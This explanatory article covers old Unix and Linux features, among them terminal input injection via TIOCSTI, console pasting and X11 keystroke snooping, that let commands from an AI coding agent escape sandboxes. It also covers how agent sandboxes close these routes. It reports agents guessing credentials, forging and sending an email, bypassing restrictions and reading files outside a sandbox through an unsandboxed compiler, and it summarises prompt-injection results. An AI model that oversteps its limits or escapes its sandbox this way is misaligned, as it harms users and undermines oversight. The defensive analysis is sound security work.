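# Old operating system features that expose a computer when an AI agent runs in the user's session

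## What changes when an AI agent runs in a user's session?

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it run commands, edit files or operate applications. People install and start this software, the agent program, like any other program. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. Many people start one from a terminal on their own computer, while logged in to their own account.

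Desktop and Unix-like operating systems, such as Linux and macOS, have traditionally let one user's programs do a great deal to one another. A program could type into a terminal it shared with others, watch the screen, read the clipboard, use keys the user had unlocked, and inherit environment variables, which are named text values that a program passes to the programs it starts. These features rest on the usually unstated assumption that whatever runs in a login session is working for the person who logged in. An AI agent has the same access as any other program in the session, but it may make mistakes or act on text that a stranger wrote.

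### From a proposal to a running process

A process is a running program. Each process has a user ID, an integer that the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks when the process tries to open a file or signal another process. When one process (the parent) starts another (the child), the child inherits copies of the parent's user and group IDs, according to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)* entry.

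A login session is everything that runs under one user's login, along with its terminals, display, sockets and variables. The kernel also defines a narrower kind of session, a set of processes that share a session ID and one controlling terminal, which supplies their typed input and whose interrupt key stops them. Child processes inherit membership in this session too. Processes that share no terminal can still exchange data through a Unix socket, a local connection point that usually has a file path. *UNIX(7)* in the Linux Programmer's Manual also describes a Linux-specific type of socket whose name is independent of the filesystem.

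When a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, the agent program combines the request, the earlier conversation and a description of the available tools into one text and sends it to the model, which often runs on a company's servers. The model returns a structured reply proposing a tool call, such as running the test suite. The agent program extracts the tool and its arguments from the reply and checks them against its permission rules. In Claude Code, these rules can allow the call, block it or require the user's approval, according to Anthropic's deployment guide. If the call passes, the agent program starts a shell as a child process, and the shell starts the test runner as its own child. The agent program then adds the output to the text, and the model proposes the next step. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes this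 loop for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and related agents. Coding agents follow the same pattern.

The test runner's credentials don show that the model chose to run it. It has the developer's user ID and shares the developer's terminal, unless some program along the way has opened a new session. Without further limits, it can open the developer's private keys as easily as the test files. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, a provisional guide, lists what people who run online services usually have on their computers: cloud credentials, SSH keys (for logging in to other machines), access tokens, and a route into infrastructure that can affect production systems.

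### Why systems protected users from each other

The rules come from computers that many people shared. On a timesharing service, customers rented time on one large computer and needed protection from each other, and file permissions worked well for this. Few people had reason to guard against the programs they ran themselves, such as a text editor.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) gives a further reason. A system that attaches to each file a list of who may use it needs stable names to put on the list. Processes start and end constantly, so a list of processes would be out of date almost at once, whereas people and their accounts change slowly. Such systems therefore treat all of an account's processes as one subject, and usually only an administrator can add another subject. Miller, Yee and Shapiro knew of no such system that treated individual processes as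 separate subjects. Some later systems divide rights more finely, such as Android, which gives each app its own user ID. But a program that someone starts from a terminal on a Linux desktop still normally runs with all the rights of the account.

Ambient authority is the power a process has merely because of where it runs or which user it runs as. Miller and colleagues define it as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user", and compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens by itself for the right person. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails. The alternative is to give the program only the open file it needs, which limits its authority to its task.

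Ambient authority can lead a program to use a permission for something it wasn't granted for. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a timesharing company, that had permission to write to a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and Tymshare lost its billing information. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own licence. It could not specify which one a given request relied on. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but then found programs that needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they required fourteen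 boolean operators.

A deputy, in this sense, is a program that manages authority from more than one source, and a confused deputy is one that somebody has manipulated into misusing that authority. An agent does not quite fit this definition because most of its authority comes from one source, the user. Its instructions, however, can come from anywhere, including a web page, a bug report, or the output of the last command. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents of the OpenClaw type and found that all four fed trusted and untrusted data into the same model context, whereas Hardy's compiler received the file name in a slot meant for file names.

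### What "untrusted" means

"Untrusted" describes an agent that makes mistakes, one that someone else steers, or one that runs someone else's hostile code. The agent itself need not be malicious. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) assumes agents that are "benign but fallible".

An agent can also err by trying too hard to finish its task. In February 2026 Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.6 on screen-based tasks that testers had made impossible. The model frequently worked around the obstacle without asking, even when its instructions discouraged this. When asked to forward an email that was not in the inbox, it sometimes wrote the email itself and sent it. Such conduct is much rarer in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Fable 5.1 circumvented restrictions in under 0.01% of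 the completions that the company monitored internally, and describes these cases as attempts to finish the user's task. The same document reports that in computer-use tests, when Anthropic's models reached a login screen and had not been given credentials, they tried to guess or otherwise obtain them.

Prompt injection is text that makes an agent follow someone else's instructions when the agent reads it, for example in a code repository's README file. How often it works depends heavily on the attacker. The security firm Gray Swan built a benchmark from 1,804 attacks that had transferred well from one model to another. Anthropic reports that these attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases on one attempt and 1.0% within fifteen attempts; for most models from other developers, the rate within fifteen attempts was between 24% and 53%.

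An automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the test's own coding scenarios did far better, succeeding in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1. That fell to 13% once Anthropic switched on a safeguard that inspects tool results before the model acts on them. Even then, the attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic considers the attacker's advantages unrealistic, which seems fair, since outsiders rarely know the deployment they are attacking or get 200 tries unnoticed. In every successful attack, a safety filter had diverted the request to an older model, but that is limited comfort to users, who get whichever model answers. According to the University of Cambridge guide, nobody has a reliable way to guarantee that an agent will never be steered by what it reads.

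Goel ran a smaller experiment with a simple agent built on GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model. Without defences, the agent followed instructions planted in repository files in 90% of runs, and in every run of another scenario it accessed secrets held in environment variables. Goel designed the scenarios to show the risk and ran each one ten times, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens at work. They do show that the agent could get the secrets without exploiting a software flaw, because it already had access to them.

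Malicious packages are the clearest case. Software projects depend on other people's code, and an agent that installs a package may run whatever the package contains as a child process with the user's rights. This can happen even if the model has read no malicious instructions. Add-ons for agents carry the same risk. Pirch and colleagues note that in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious third-party "skills", which are packages of instructions, sometimes including programs, that extend what an agent can do.

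### Was any program of the same user always this dangerous?

An AI agent's commands have the same rights as a text editor or a game running under the same account. Hardy had already observed that whoever runs a program yields their authority to it, and that Trojan horses depend on this. Malware that steals passwords from a desktop uses the access that all of the user's programs have.

Control over which programs got in kept this arrangement tolerable. Users installed software from sources they had some reason to trust, vendors signed it, and scanners looked for known malicious code. A program that behaved safely one day would generally do so the next, because its code had not changed. That is less true of an agent because, as Anthropic explains, its actions come from context and goals as it works rather than from code paths that a programmer fixed in advance. An attacker may therefore need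 only to place a paragraph in a file that the agent will read, instead of installing a program on the machine. A valid signature on the agent program does not protect against this.

Opening a hostile file in an ordinary editor is usually safe unless the editor has a bug. An agent has a shell by design, so it can act on what it reads in the file even if the software has no bug. It can also try another approach when the first one fails, as Opus 4.6 did in the impossible tasks.

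The objection is right about the features, but the conclusion people tend to draw from it, that nothing needs doing, is wrong. Unlike malware, which arrives unannounced, an agent program starts its commands openly and can limit each one before it runs, which gives the defender an advantage that the objection leaves out.

### Sandboxes and their parts

A sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system, on what a process and its children can reach. It differs from the permission rules in an agent program. A rule judges a proposed command before it starts, while a sandbox goes on applying to whatever the command does afterwards, including things that neither the user nor the model foresaw. The usual building blocks are these:

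- Namespaces, on Linux, give a process its own view of the filesystem, the list of processes or the network.
- Bubblewrap is a small Linux tool that uses namespaces to start a program with only chosen parts of the filesystem in view.
- Seccomp, also on Linux, filters system calls, the requests that a process makes to the kernel.
- Landlock lets an ordinary Linux process give up access to files, and on newer kernels to some network operations, for itself and its later children.
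- Seatbelt is the macOS mechanism, in which a profile sets out the operations that a process may perform.

Developers combine these sandboxing mechanisms. For example, Anthropic's sandbox runtime uses bubblewrap and a separate network namespace on Linux, and Seatbelt on macOS. All five mechanisms leave the process on the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let the process bypass them. Containers have the same weakness, but virtual machines largely avoid it because they run their own kernel.

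### Three kinds of exposure

The old features expose a user in different ways, and a defence against one may do nothing about another.

The most familiar risk is that a program can read secrets it doesn't need, such as a password on the clipboard, a token in an environment variable or a private message on the screen. With an agent, the secret may also spread beyond the program that read it, because the agent program adds each command's output to the text it sends to the model. If the model runs on another machine, a token that a command happens to print is sent off the user's computer, even if nobody tried to steal it.

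A program can act as the user without knowing any of the user's secrets. For example, if it can ask a key agent (a background program that holds unlocked private keys) for a signature, it can log in to a server without seeing the key. Anthropic recommends keeping credentials where the AI agent can't read them, in a proxy that adds them to outgoing requests. This stops the AI agent from copying a credential, but it can still be misled into using one. Anthropic warns in the same guide that the agent can send data to any address the proxy permits. Preventing such misuse requires limiting what each credential permits or asking the user at the time of use.

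In the third kind, the agent's command gets a program outside the sandbox to act for it. A sandbox restricts a process and its descendants, but the user's shell, the display server (which draws windows and passes on keystrokes) and various background services were already running with the user's full rights when the command started. If the command can reach one of them through a shared terminal, the display or a socket, it can send a request that the program then carries out, which makes that program the confused deputy. A mild case occurred in external testing of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports that in one of thousands of trials, the model obtained files from outside its sandbox through a compiler that was not sandboxed, a flaw the tester has since fixed. Tighter file rules on the sandboxed process would not necessarily have helped, because a different process opened the files. Preventing this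 kind of exposure requires closing the channel or having the program at the other end check who sent each request and what it is for.

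## How can one program type into another's terminal, and which systems have stopped it?

An agent's commands often share a terminal with the user's shell. For decades, most Unix-like systems let a program insert characters into its terminal as if someone had typed them, using a request called TIOCSTI. Several systems have since removed or restricted the request, and since 2023 Linux has had a setting that can turn it off.

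### The input queue

When someone presses a key, the kernel puts the character in the terminal's input queue, where it waits until a program reads from the terminal. If someone types a command during a long build, the shell reads the line from the queue and runs it once the build finishes. Terminal windows work the same way, except that the keys arrive through a pseudo-terminal, a pair of connected endpoints. The program that draws the window holds one end, and the shell uses the other as if it were a physical terminal.

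TIOCSTI puts one byte into this queue. The Linux man-pages' *TIOCSTI(2const)* (2026) describes it as "faking input". The queue doesn't record where bytes came from, so a shell cannot check whether a byte was typed. Abhinav Saxena (2025), who proposed kernel tests for TIOCSTI, wrote that it makes input appear "as if the user typed those characters".

The request once had ordinary uses in the C shell and Berkeley's mail program, according to *TIOCSTI is a kernel problem* (de Boyne Pollard, 2023). The early C shell left line editing to the kernel, so when it completed a file name, it had to push the missing letters back into the input queue to let the user keep editing the line. The mail program used the same method for editing message headers. Modern shells don't need the request because they read each key themselves and keep the line in their own memory.

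In *stty bug + effects*, Guy Harris explained in 1984 that a program on Berkeley Unix could use TIOCSTI to fake typed input only on its own controlling terminal, unless it ran as the super-user. He was answering a poster who had tried to type into someone else's terminal and failed, but was not sure how the system prevented it. Linux still applied essentially the same test in 2022. The rule protects users from each other, but it doesn't stop a program from typing into a terminal it shares with another program.

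### A sandbox with the terminal still attached

Suppose a developer starts an agent from a shell, and the agent program runs a build command in a sandbox that allows writing only to the project's folder. If the developer's terminal is still the command's controlling terminal, and the kernel permits TIOCSTI, the command can put text in the terminal's input queue. The shell later reads that text and runs it with the developer's full rights. The shell is then the confused deputy, and the sandbox's file rules do not apply to it. Arch Linux's *bwrap*, the manual page for bubblewrap, warns about this and cites a 2017 vulnerability report.

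Administrators had the same problem long before agents. Someone who uses `su` or `sudo` to start a program under a less privileged account may leave that program on the same terminal as a root shell. De Boyne Pollard lists five vulnerability reports about TIOCSTI, with numbers from 2013 to 2017, and argues that people kept wrongly blaming the programs that started the less privileged command. The feature was in the kernel, and a change there would protect all of those programs at once.

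### From the 1985 warning to Linux 6.2

John Bruner warned the Security Digest mailing list about TIOCSTI in 1985, according to *TIOCSTI hardening*, a timeline on the OpenBSD security site isopenbsdsecu.re. In 1989, Ken Stauffer and Theo de Raadt wrote a well-known attack on SunOS that used it. AT&T's System V never had the request. De Boyne Pollard points to Usenet discussions from around 1990 in which people described restrictions on it in other commercial versions of Unix. Linus Torvalds still added it to Linux in December 1993.

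The modern restrictions began with Android, which has had a list of permitted terminal requests since June 2015. Google's Nick Kralevich (2017) wrote that Android 8.0 dropped TIOCSTI and other terminal requests. In February 2016 grsecurity, a set of security patches maintained outside the official Linux kernel, gained an option to restrict TIOCSTI. Federico Bento was meanwhile reporting a series of TIOCSTI vulnerabilities, and the Pwnie Awards' *The 2017 Pwnie Winner For Epic Achievement* (2017) largely credits those reports for the change in attitude.

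De Raadt, by then the leader of OpenBSD, disabled TIOCSTI there on 28 June 2017, which broke very little. Todd C. Miller (2017) reported that only two programs in the base system had used it, the C shell and mail, and that OpenBSD had rewritten both to read one character at a time. Christos Zoulas (2017) reported that tcsh, a widely used successor to the C shell, had one editing function that relied on TIOCSTI, but that no key triggered it by default and few people knew about it. NetBSD restricted TIOCSTI to root, as Zoulas confirmed in 2023.

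Linux developers rejected the same idea in 2017. *Patchset to Restrict Unprivileged TIOCSTI TTY Command Injection* (Brown, 2017) proposed a build option and a run-time setting modelled on grsecurity's. Alan Cox, a long-standing kernel developer, turned down several versions. Openwall's Solar Designer (2017) summarised the objection as saying that programs should give less trusted commands a new pseudo-terminal anyway, and that TIOCSTI was not the only way to cause trouble on a shared terminal. Solar Designer replied that the other ways seemed either less harmful or less general.

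Cox was right that a separate terminal is the more thorough defence, and a second way to inject input was later found on text consoles. But setting one up is a lot of work for a small program. According to De Boyne Pollard, `su` or `sudo` would have to create the pseudo-terminal, pass signals to the child, handle its suspension, keep the login name consistent and copy every character in both directions. Many programs never did this, and their users stayed exposed while kernel developers waited for the programs to change.

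In October 2022 Kees Cook tried again with a smaller change. Cook (2022), in *tty: Allow TIOCSTI to be disabled*, complained that earlier attempts had turned into discussions of a general filter for terminal and device requests, which he called "hugely over-engineered" because attackers were using only TIOCSTI. The tools that once relied on TIOCSTI no longer needed it or were rarely compiled with the code that used it. Within about two weeks, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's terminal code, agreed to take the patches, and they appeared in Linux 6.2 in February 2023.

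### What the Linux setting does

Cook's change adds a setting, `dev.tty.legacy_tiocsti`, that an administrator can change on a running system. The build option `CONFIG_LEGACY_TIOCSTI` sets its initial value. If the setting is 1, the old rule applies and a program may insert characters into its own controlling terminal, but if it is 0, the kernel blocks the attempt.

The official Linux kernel leaves TIOCSTI on unless whoever builds it turns it off, even though the option's help text advises people to enable it only after confirming that their software depends on it. A reviewer of the patch objected that the default should be off, but the Linux kernel's source shows that it was still on in version 6.7. The reason is probably the kernel developers' usual reluctance to break existing programs, and events soon gave that caution some support.

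Cook's help text was wrong to describe TIOCSTI as having no meaningful practical use left. BRLTTY, the program that connects braille displays to the Linux text console, used it to pass on what blind users typed on their braille keyboards. One participant in a Linaro-hosted kernel discussion (2023) noted that BRLTTY's documentation described TIOCSTI as a fallback for a virtual keyboard device. The developers might therefore have expected little damage, but in June 2023 users found that braille keyboard input and cursor movement had stopped working on newer kernels. In the thread *Cursor routing not longer working with kernel 6.3 on Debian testing* (Hudson, 2023), one of them was advised to turn the old behaviour back on for the whole machine. Fenrir, a screen reader also named in the Linaro discussion, used TIOCSTI for copying and pasting.

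Samuel Thibault's *TIOCSTI: always enable for CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, proposed that July, is a narrower remedy that lets a process with that capability use the request even when the setting is 0. Linux divides the powers of root into capabilities, and CAP_SYS_ADMIN is one of the broadest. BRLTTY has it, but an agent running from an ordinary account normally does not. BRLTTY is the example in the current help text, reproduced in *Allow legacy TIOCSTI usage*. The exception also means that the setting does not restrain an agent running as root on the host.

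The Linux manual dates the capability rule to version 6.2, but Cook's original code blocked everyone, including root. Ondrej Mosnacek, who works on Linux security, reported in March 2023 that the run-time setting was unusable without a further fix, so people whose kernels came with TIOCSTI disabled could not easily enable it.

### Which distributions have turned it off

Most people run a kernel that their distribution built, so its choice matters more than the official default.

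- Arch Linux had TIOCSTI off by 1 March 2023, when a user reported in Arch Linux's *Get Input/output error from ioctl after updating today* (2023) that a script for placing text at the shell prompt had stopped working, even as root.
- Debian switched it off in May 2023 in kernel packages meant for Debian 13 ("trixie"), as Debian's *Bug#1033095* (2023) records. Debian 12 ("bookworm") uses Linux 6.1, which came out before the switch existed. Debian's kernel maintainers expected to leave TIOCSTI enabled there even if someone added the switch to 6.1.
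- Ubuntu's kernel team took up the change for its development kernel after Cascardo (2023) proposed it. The accompanying test was that an ordinary user could not use TIOCSTI while a process with CAP_SYS_ADMIN still could. Andrea Righi (2024) applied it on 2 January 2024, which should cover Ubuntu 24.04 and later.
- Oracle Linux leaves the step to administrators. Oracle's *TIOCSTI Hardening Option* recommends always setting the value to 0.

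On any other distribution, an administrator can check whether TIOCSTI is allowed by reading `dev.tty.legacy_tiocsti`. If the setting does not exist, the kernel is probably older than 6.2 and permits TIOCSTI. Research clusters often run such kernels, for example 5.4 or 5.15, according to *Security Policy*, the documentation of an agent sandbox for these clusters. *Security Policy* also describes TIOCSTI as off by default from 6.2 onwards, which is true of some distributions' kernels but not of the official one. An administrator who checks only the version number may therefore wrongly think a machine is safe.

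FreeBSD still permits the request. Its developers removed TIOCSTI but later restored it for programs such as mail, although the developer who restored it thought it was a bad idea in principle. In February 2026, Wout Decré's report *TTY injection using TIOCSTI* (2026) requested a setting like the Linux one. It showed that a program in a jail, FreeBSD's form of container, could get commands run on the host if an administrator had started it from a root terminal. In April 2026, the report was still marked "New" and no individual developer was handling it.

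Experience with FreeBSD's derivatives suggests that restricting or removing TIOCSTI in FreeBSD would cause few problems. HardenedBSD, a version of FreeBSD with extra protections, has had a setting to control TIOCSTI since March 2023 and forbids it by default. ElectroBSD, another derivative, removed it in 2017, and its developer Fabian Keil reported noticing no problems. FreeBSD's Ed Maste (2023) replied to Keil that tcsh should still compile and work without it. None of them mentioned braille users, though, and the Linux experience is a reason to consult those users first.

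### The Linux console's copy and paste

A second Linux request, TIOCLINUX, has a similar effect. It controls several functions of the kernel's own text consoles, the full-screen terminals that exist without a graphical desktop. One function pastes selected text into the console's input, and the mouse program gpm uses it to provide copy and paste. Jakub Wilk drew attention to this function on the oss-security mailing list in March 2023, soon after the Linux 6.2 release.

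Hanno Böck (2023) judged TIOCLINUX much less serious than TIOCSTI, since it does not work in a terminal window or over SSH, and drafted a switch to block the whole request. Wilk (2023) agreed about the severity but pointed out that a complete block would break TIOCLINUX functions unrelated to copying and pasting. The kernel developers accepted a narrower version. Since Linux 6.7, released in early 2024, a program needs CAP_SYS_ADMIN for the selection and pasting functions, while the rest work as before. A later kernel change loosened this requirement too far for one function, mouse reporting, and a 2025 fix restored it (Aqua Security).

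TIOCLINUX poses little risk to a developer who runs an agent in a terminal window. The risk is greater on a server where someone works at the text console.

### Replies from the terminal

The terminal itself can also add characters to the input queue. Programs control a terminal by printing control sequences, which are strings of characters that do things such as move the cursor or change colours. Some sequences request information, such as the cursor's position, and the terminal sends the reply through the same channel as the user's typing. On many early terminals, a program could also make the terminal store text and send it back later. The computer received that text as if it came from the keyboard.

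A Usenet poster who signed as smb (1982) thought in *Great gaping security hole* that almost any site with sophisticated terminals was vulnerable. IBM's 3270 terminals were among the safest because, at least on a local connection, the command to transmit the screen travelled separately from the text. This version of the problem required only that the victim display a message or file, not that a program run on the victim's machine.

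The early remedy was to filter the text. TUHS's *Slaying Gould dragon with a wooden*, a 1986 discussion in the archive of the Unix Heritage Society, recommends that mail readers and the program for messaging other users stop passing the escape character, which begins most control sequences, to the terminal. It also acknowledges that this does not protect someone who prints a file to the screen. Later terminal programs would not send back text that a program had chosen. For example, xterm does not report its window title by default, though it still responds to queries about the cursor.

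An agent program can apply the 1986 remedy fairly easily, because it usually collects a command's output before showing it and can remove control sequences then. Output that a command writes directly to the user's terminal bypasses this filter, whatever the value of `dev.tty.legacy_tiocsti`.

### How agent sandboxes keep commands off the terminal

Sandbox developers cannot assume that the kernel refuses TIOCSTI, since their users run many different systems. Several agent sandboxes rely on Bubblewrap, which doesn't block TIOCSTI automatically. Its developers describe it as a tool for building sandboxes, with the protection "entirely determined by the arguments" that the calling program supplies. According to its documentation, callers should either start a new session or filter out TIOCSTI. An agent program that does neither may restrict file access well and still let sandboxed programs type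 into the user's terminal.

#### Starting a new session

Bubblewrap's `--new-session` option moves the sandboxed command into a new kernel session that has no controlling terminal. The 1980s rule lets an unprivileged process insert input only into its own controlling terminal, so an unprivileged command in the sandbox can't insert anything into the user's terminal.

Running a sandboxed command in a separate session disrupts job control. The kernel sorts the processes in a session into process groups, and the terminal's interrupt and suspend keys send signals to the foreground group, as Made of Bugs' *A Brief Introduction to termios* (2010) explains. A command in another session does not receive those signals, so Ctrl-C no longer interrupts it directly. Ctrl-Z, which according to GNU's *Job Control Basics* normally stops a program and returns the user to the shell, also has no effect. An interactive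 shell in such a sandbox can no longer move its own jobs between foreground and background.

This hardly matters for a test run that an agent started, since nobody is typing to it. Codex uses this method on Linux. OpenAI's *vendor bubblewrap and wire it with FFI*, a change to the Codex code from February 2026, starts bubblewrap with a new session. It also has bubblewrap kill the sandboxed command if its parent dies, which helps when Ctrl-C cannot reach the command. By April, OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026) listed bubblewrap as the default. In the February version, if a user granted write access to the whole disk, commands ran without bubblewrap and its new session. The new session would have added little protection in that case, because a command with such access could alter the shell's startup files anyway.

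#### Filtering the request

Detaching is much less suitable when the agent program itself is inside the sandbox, because the user types to that program and it needs a working terminal. There is still good reason to put it there. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not cover hooks (commands that run automatically at set points), local tool servers and some other helpers, which run with the user's full access. Anthropic suggests running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime to put everything behind one boundary.

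The developer of agent-locker, a small sandbox for coding agents, chose a seccomp filter that refuses TIOCSTI and allows every other terminal request, because an interactive agent needs its controlling terminal to learn that the window has changed size, to receive Ctrl-C, and to read keys one at a time. Landlock, which agent-locker uses for files, could not block TIOCSTI alone because it allows or refuses device requests as a group. It also does not cover a terminal that the process already had open when the sandbox began.

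A filter causes the user almost no inconvenience, since few programs inside an agent's sandbox have any reason to type into their own terminal. But someone must know each dangerous request in advance, so a filter written in 2022 against TIOCSTI alone would have missed TIOCLINUX. The cluster sandbox in *Security Policy* blocks both. It has to block TIOCLINUX completely, because a seccomp filter can read only the numbers passed in a system call, and the number that distinguishes pasting from the other functions is stored in memory that the filter cannot read. This also blocks the functions unrelated to pasting, which the kernel's own restriction does not affect, but the sandbox's maintainers say that no legitimate program in it uses console pasting.

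#### Giving the agent its own terminal

In 2017, Cox wanted to give the sandboxed program its own pseudo-terminal, with a relay program outside the sandbox copying keystrokes in and output back. If the agent or one of its commands uses TIOCSTI, the characters go into the input queue of this inner terminal, where only sandboxed programs read them. Job control can work normally inside the sandbox.

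The relay has a lot to do. ai-jail, an agent sandbox that works this way, keeps a complete model of the screen in memory so it can resize the inner terminal and redraw its contents whenever the user changes the window. It also treats ordinary scrolling output differently from full-screen programs such as text editors. Mistakes in this code garble the screen or drop keystrokes, which users notice at once. The relay must also pass output through to the real terminal, so a separate pseudo-terminal does not by itself filter control sequences.

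A new session is the simplest choice for a command that needs no keyboard, and a filter suits an interactive agent whose developer doesn't want to write a relay. Either can be combined with turning TIOCSTI off in the kernel. One of bubblewrap's maintainers, smcv (2023), considered the kernel change the long-term answer but refused a proposal to deprecate `--new-session`. The kernel setting also protects people who use `su` or a sandbox whose developer didn't consider terminals. On FreeBSD and older Linux kernels, the program that starts the agent's commands still has to provide the protection.

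## What can a program see and do once it reaches the display server?

A terminal window gets its keystrokes from the display server, so a command that cannot use TIOCSTI may still be able to type into the user's shell through that server. On Linux, this depends mainly on whether programs use X11 or the newer Wayland protocol. Under X11, any program that connects can normally monitor the keyboard, copy the contents of other programs' windows and send input to those programs. Wayland gives ordinary programs no general means of doing these things. GNOME and KDE Plasma, the two best-known Linux desktops, had removed their X11 sessions by October 2026, but X11 programs still run on them through a compatibility layer, where they can observe each other.

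### How a program connects to X11

In X11, the display server is called an X server, and the programs that connect to it are called clients. The usual X server on Linux is Xorg. A client finds the server through the `DISPLAY` environment variable, which the desktop sets at login and later programs inherit. A client on the same machine as the server normally communicates with it through a Unix socket.

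The X server then decides whether to accept the connection. OpenBSD's *Xsecurity* manual page describes several methods. The usual one relies on a "cookie", a random 128-bit number. The login program creates a new cookie for each session, passes it to the X server and saves it in `.Xauthority`, a file in the user's home directory. A client reads the cookie from this file and presents it when connecting, so anyone who can read the file can use the display. Another method, `localuser`, needs no cookie. The X server gets the client's user ID from the operating system and accepts clients from particular accounts.

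Both methods can keep other people's programs off the user's screen, but neither distinguishes between the user's own programs. A command that an agent starts inherits `DISPLAY` and has the user's ID, so it can connect as easily as the user's text editor. *x11 security isolation* (2016) explains that on Linux, hiding files from a sandboxed program may not cut it off from the X server. The sandbox should therefore also have its own network namespace.

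### What the X11 protocol allows

David Wiggins worked for the X Consortium, which maintained X11 in the 1990s. In *Analysis of the X Protocol for Security Concerns* (1996), he examined about 120 kinds of request to see what harm each could do if a malicious client had already connected. Only eight, such as the request to ring the bell, raised no known concern except that a client could flood the X server with them.

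A client can check at any moment which keys are down, whichever window the user is typing in, and by checking repeatedly it can work out what the user types. It can also subscribe to the events of another client's window, capture an image of that window, or take over the keyboard so that no other client receives the input.

Clients can send each other events of any type, including key presses. These events carry a mark showing that a client sent them, but Wiggins warned that the receiving program might not check for it. XTEST, an X11 extension for automated testing, produces input without the mark.

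A client can draw in another client's window and make changes that the user would probably miss, such as altering a single pixel. Wiggins called this "alteration". Security experts often consider it worse than obvious destruction, because people may keep using the altered data for a long time. A client can also imitate another program's window to trick the user into typing a password into it.

X11 can let a sandboxed build command escape in the same way as TIOCSTI. If the command can connect to the user's X server and send key presses to the terminal window, the user's shell may run the typed text outside the sandbox. Turning off TIOCSTI or starting the command in a new kernel session does not prevent this, because the characters reach the shell through the terminal program, as real typing does. Once connected, the command can also capture private messages from the screen.

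X11 allows all this because parts of the desktop depend on it. The window manager, which is itself a client under X11, moves and frames other programs' windows. Drag and drop requires one program to find another's windows and read information about them. Screen readers and screenshot tools also need access to more than their own windows. Wiggins observed that applications usually don't touch anything that belongs to another client, but X11 gives every client the powers that only a few need.

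### The Security extension

As a remedy, *Security Extension Specification* (Wiggins, 1996) divided clients into trusted and untrusted ones. Trusted clients keep the full powers of X11 and can ask the X server for a new cookie marked as untrusted. Any program that connects with that cookie becomes an untrusted client. By default, the cookie expires after 60 seconds without a connection.

If an untrusted client asks for the contents of a trusted client's window, the X server replies that no such window exists. While the user is typing in a trusted window, the server reports to untrusted clients that no keys are down and prevents them from taking over the keyboard. When a client captured its own window, some X servers would include the contents of any window covering it, so X11's security extension requires the server to fill the covered area with a pattern. The server also hides other X11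 extensions from untrusted clients unless the server's developers consider them safe.

The extension does not restrict a program that connects as a trusted client. A command that can read the user's normal `.Xauthority` file can present the trusted cookie, and a `localuser` rule may admit the command without a cookie. The extension therefore restricts an agent's commands only if a sandbox hides that file and the X server does not accept every program with the user's ID.

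#### Too few classes

Untrusted clients have no protection from each other. Wiggins knew this in 1996 and wanted the design to allow for more than two groups of clients. There were still only two in 2008, when Seaborn, in *Questions about the SECURITY extension, and X security generally*, compared this to a multi-user operating system that allowed only two users.

Peter Hofmann, who tried out the extension in 2025, points out in an example quoted by OSnews that a web browser and a sandboxed program can spy on each other if both run as untrusted clients. The same would be true of a browser and an agent. Making the browser trusted would protect it from the agent, but a malicious web page that took control of the browser could then watch everything else on the screen.

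#### Broken programs

OSnews also reports that untrusted clients can use only two other X11 extensions, which leaves many programs without 3D acceleration, display scaling or the right keyboard layout. Text copied in an untrusted client cannot be pasted elsewhere. Firefox works, but many applications do not. OpenSSH, which can show a remote machine's X11 programs on the local screen, can connect them as untrusted clients. A reader commenting on LWN (2025), a Linux news site, recalls that for many years Debian changed OpenSSH so that it did not connect them as untrusted by default.

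Part of the problem is that the X server refuses many requests by returning an error. Wiggins chose this from six possible responses, which ranged from carrying out the request normally to disconnecting the client. Wiggins preferred to start with strict rules and loosen them once people found out which applications they broke. But hardly anyone adopted the extension, and its developers did little further work on it. Programs that weren't written to handle these errors continued to crash.

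X developers later looked for more flexible designs. *XACE Spec* (2009) describes general hooks in the X server to which developers can attach their own access rules. Keith Packard, a long-standing X developer, considered simpler changes, such as delivering input events only to the client that owns the window and turning off testing extensions by default. But he acknowledged in *Securing X* that these changes break accessibility tools.

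### Does a hostile program need the display?

In 2011 Joanna Rutkowska, the founder of Qubes OS, argued that X11 essentially nullified all other security on a Linux desktop. Graphical programs with access to the same X server were not isolated from each other, even if they ran under different user accounts or in a sandbox. Rutkowska pointed out that a standard diagnostic program with no special rights could record what the user typed into other programs, including the administrator's password. Qubes OS separates a user's activities into virtual machines and gives each one its own X server, with no access to the X server that controls the real screen. Programs within the same virtual machine can still watch each other.

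Daniel Stone, who has worked on both X11 and Wayland, was less concerned about these attacks. In *Passive and active attacks via X11. Is Wayland any better?*, a reply on the Wayland developers' mailing list, Stone (2012) called them "more or less irrelevant" because a hostile program in the session could repeatedly steal the clipboard's contents, or pretend to be the user's browser or terminal and collect every password. Stone said that Wayland did not allow the snooping and probably prevented injected keystrokes too, but mainly advised against giving an untrusted program any access to the desktop session.

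Stone's reply assumes that access to the display adds little to what a hostile program could do anyway. That was reasonable for a program with the full rights of the account, which could copy the user's private keys or change a startup file to open a fake terminal in place of the real one. A filesystem sandbox blocks these routes, so a connection to the X server may be the easiest remaining way to obtain a password or run something outside the sandbox. Hofmann makes a similar point in the passage that OSnews quotes, calling keylogging "just one of a million concerns" when a program has full access to files and the network.

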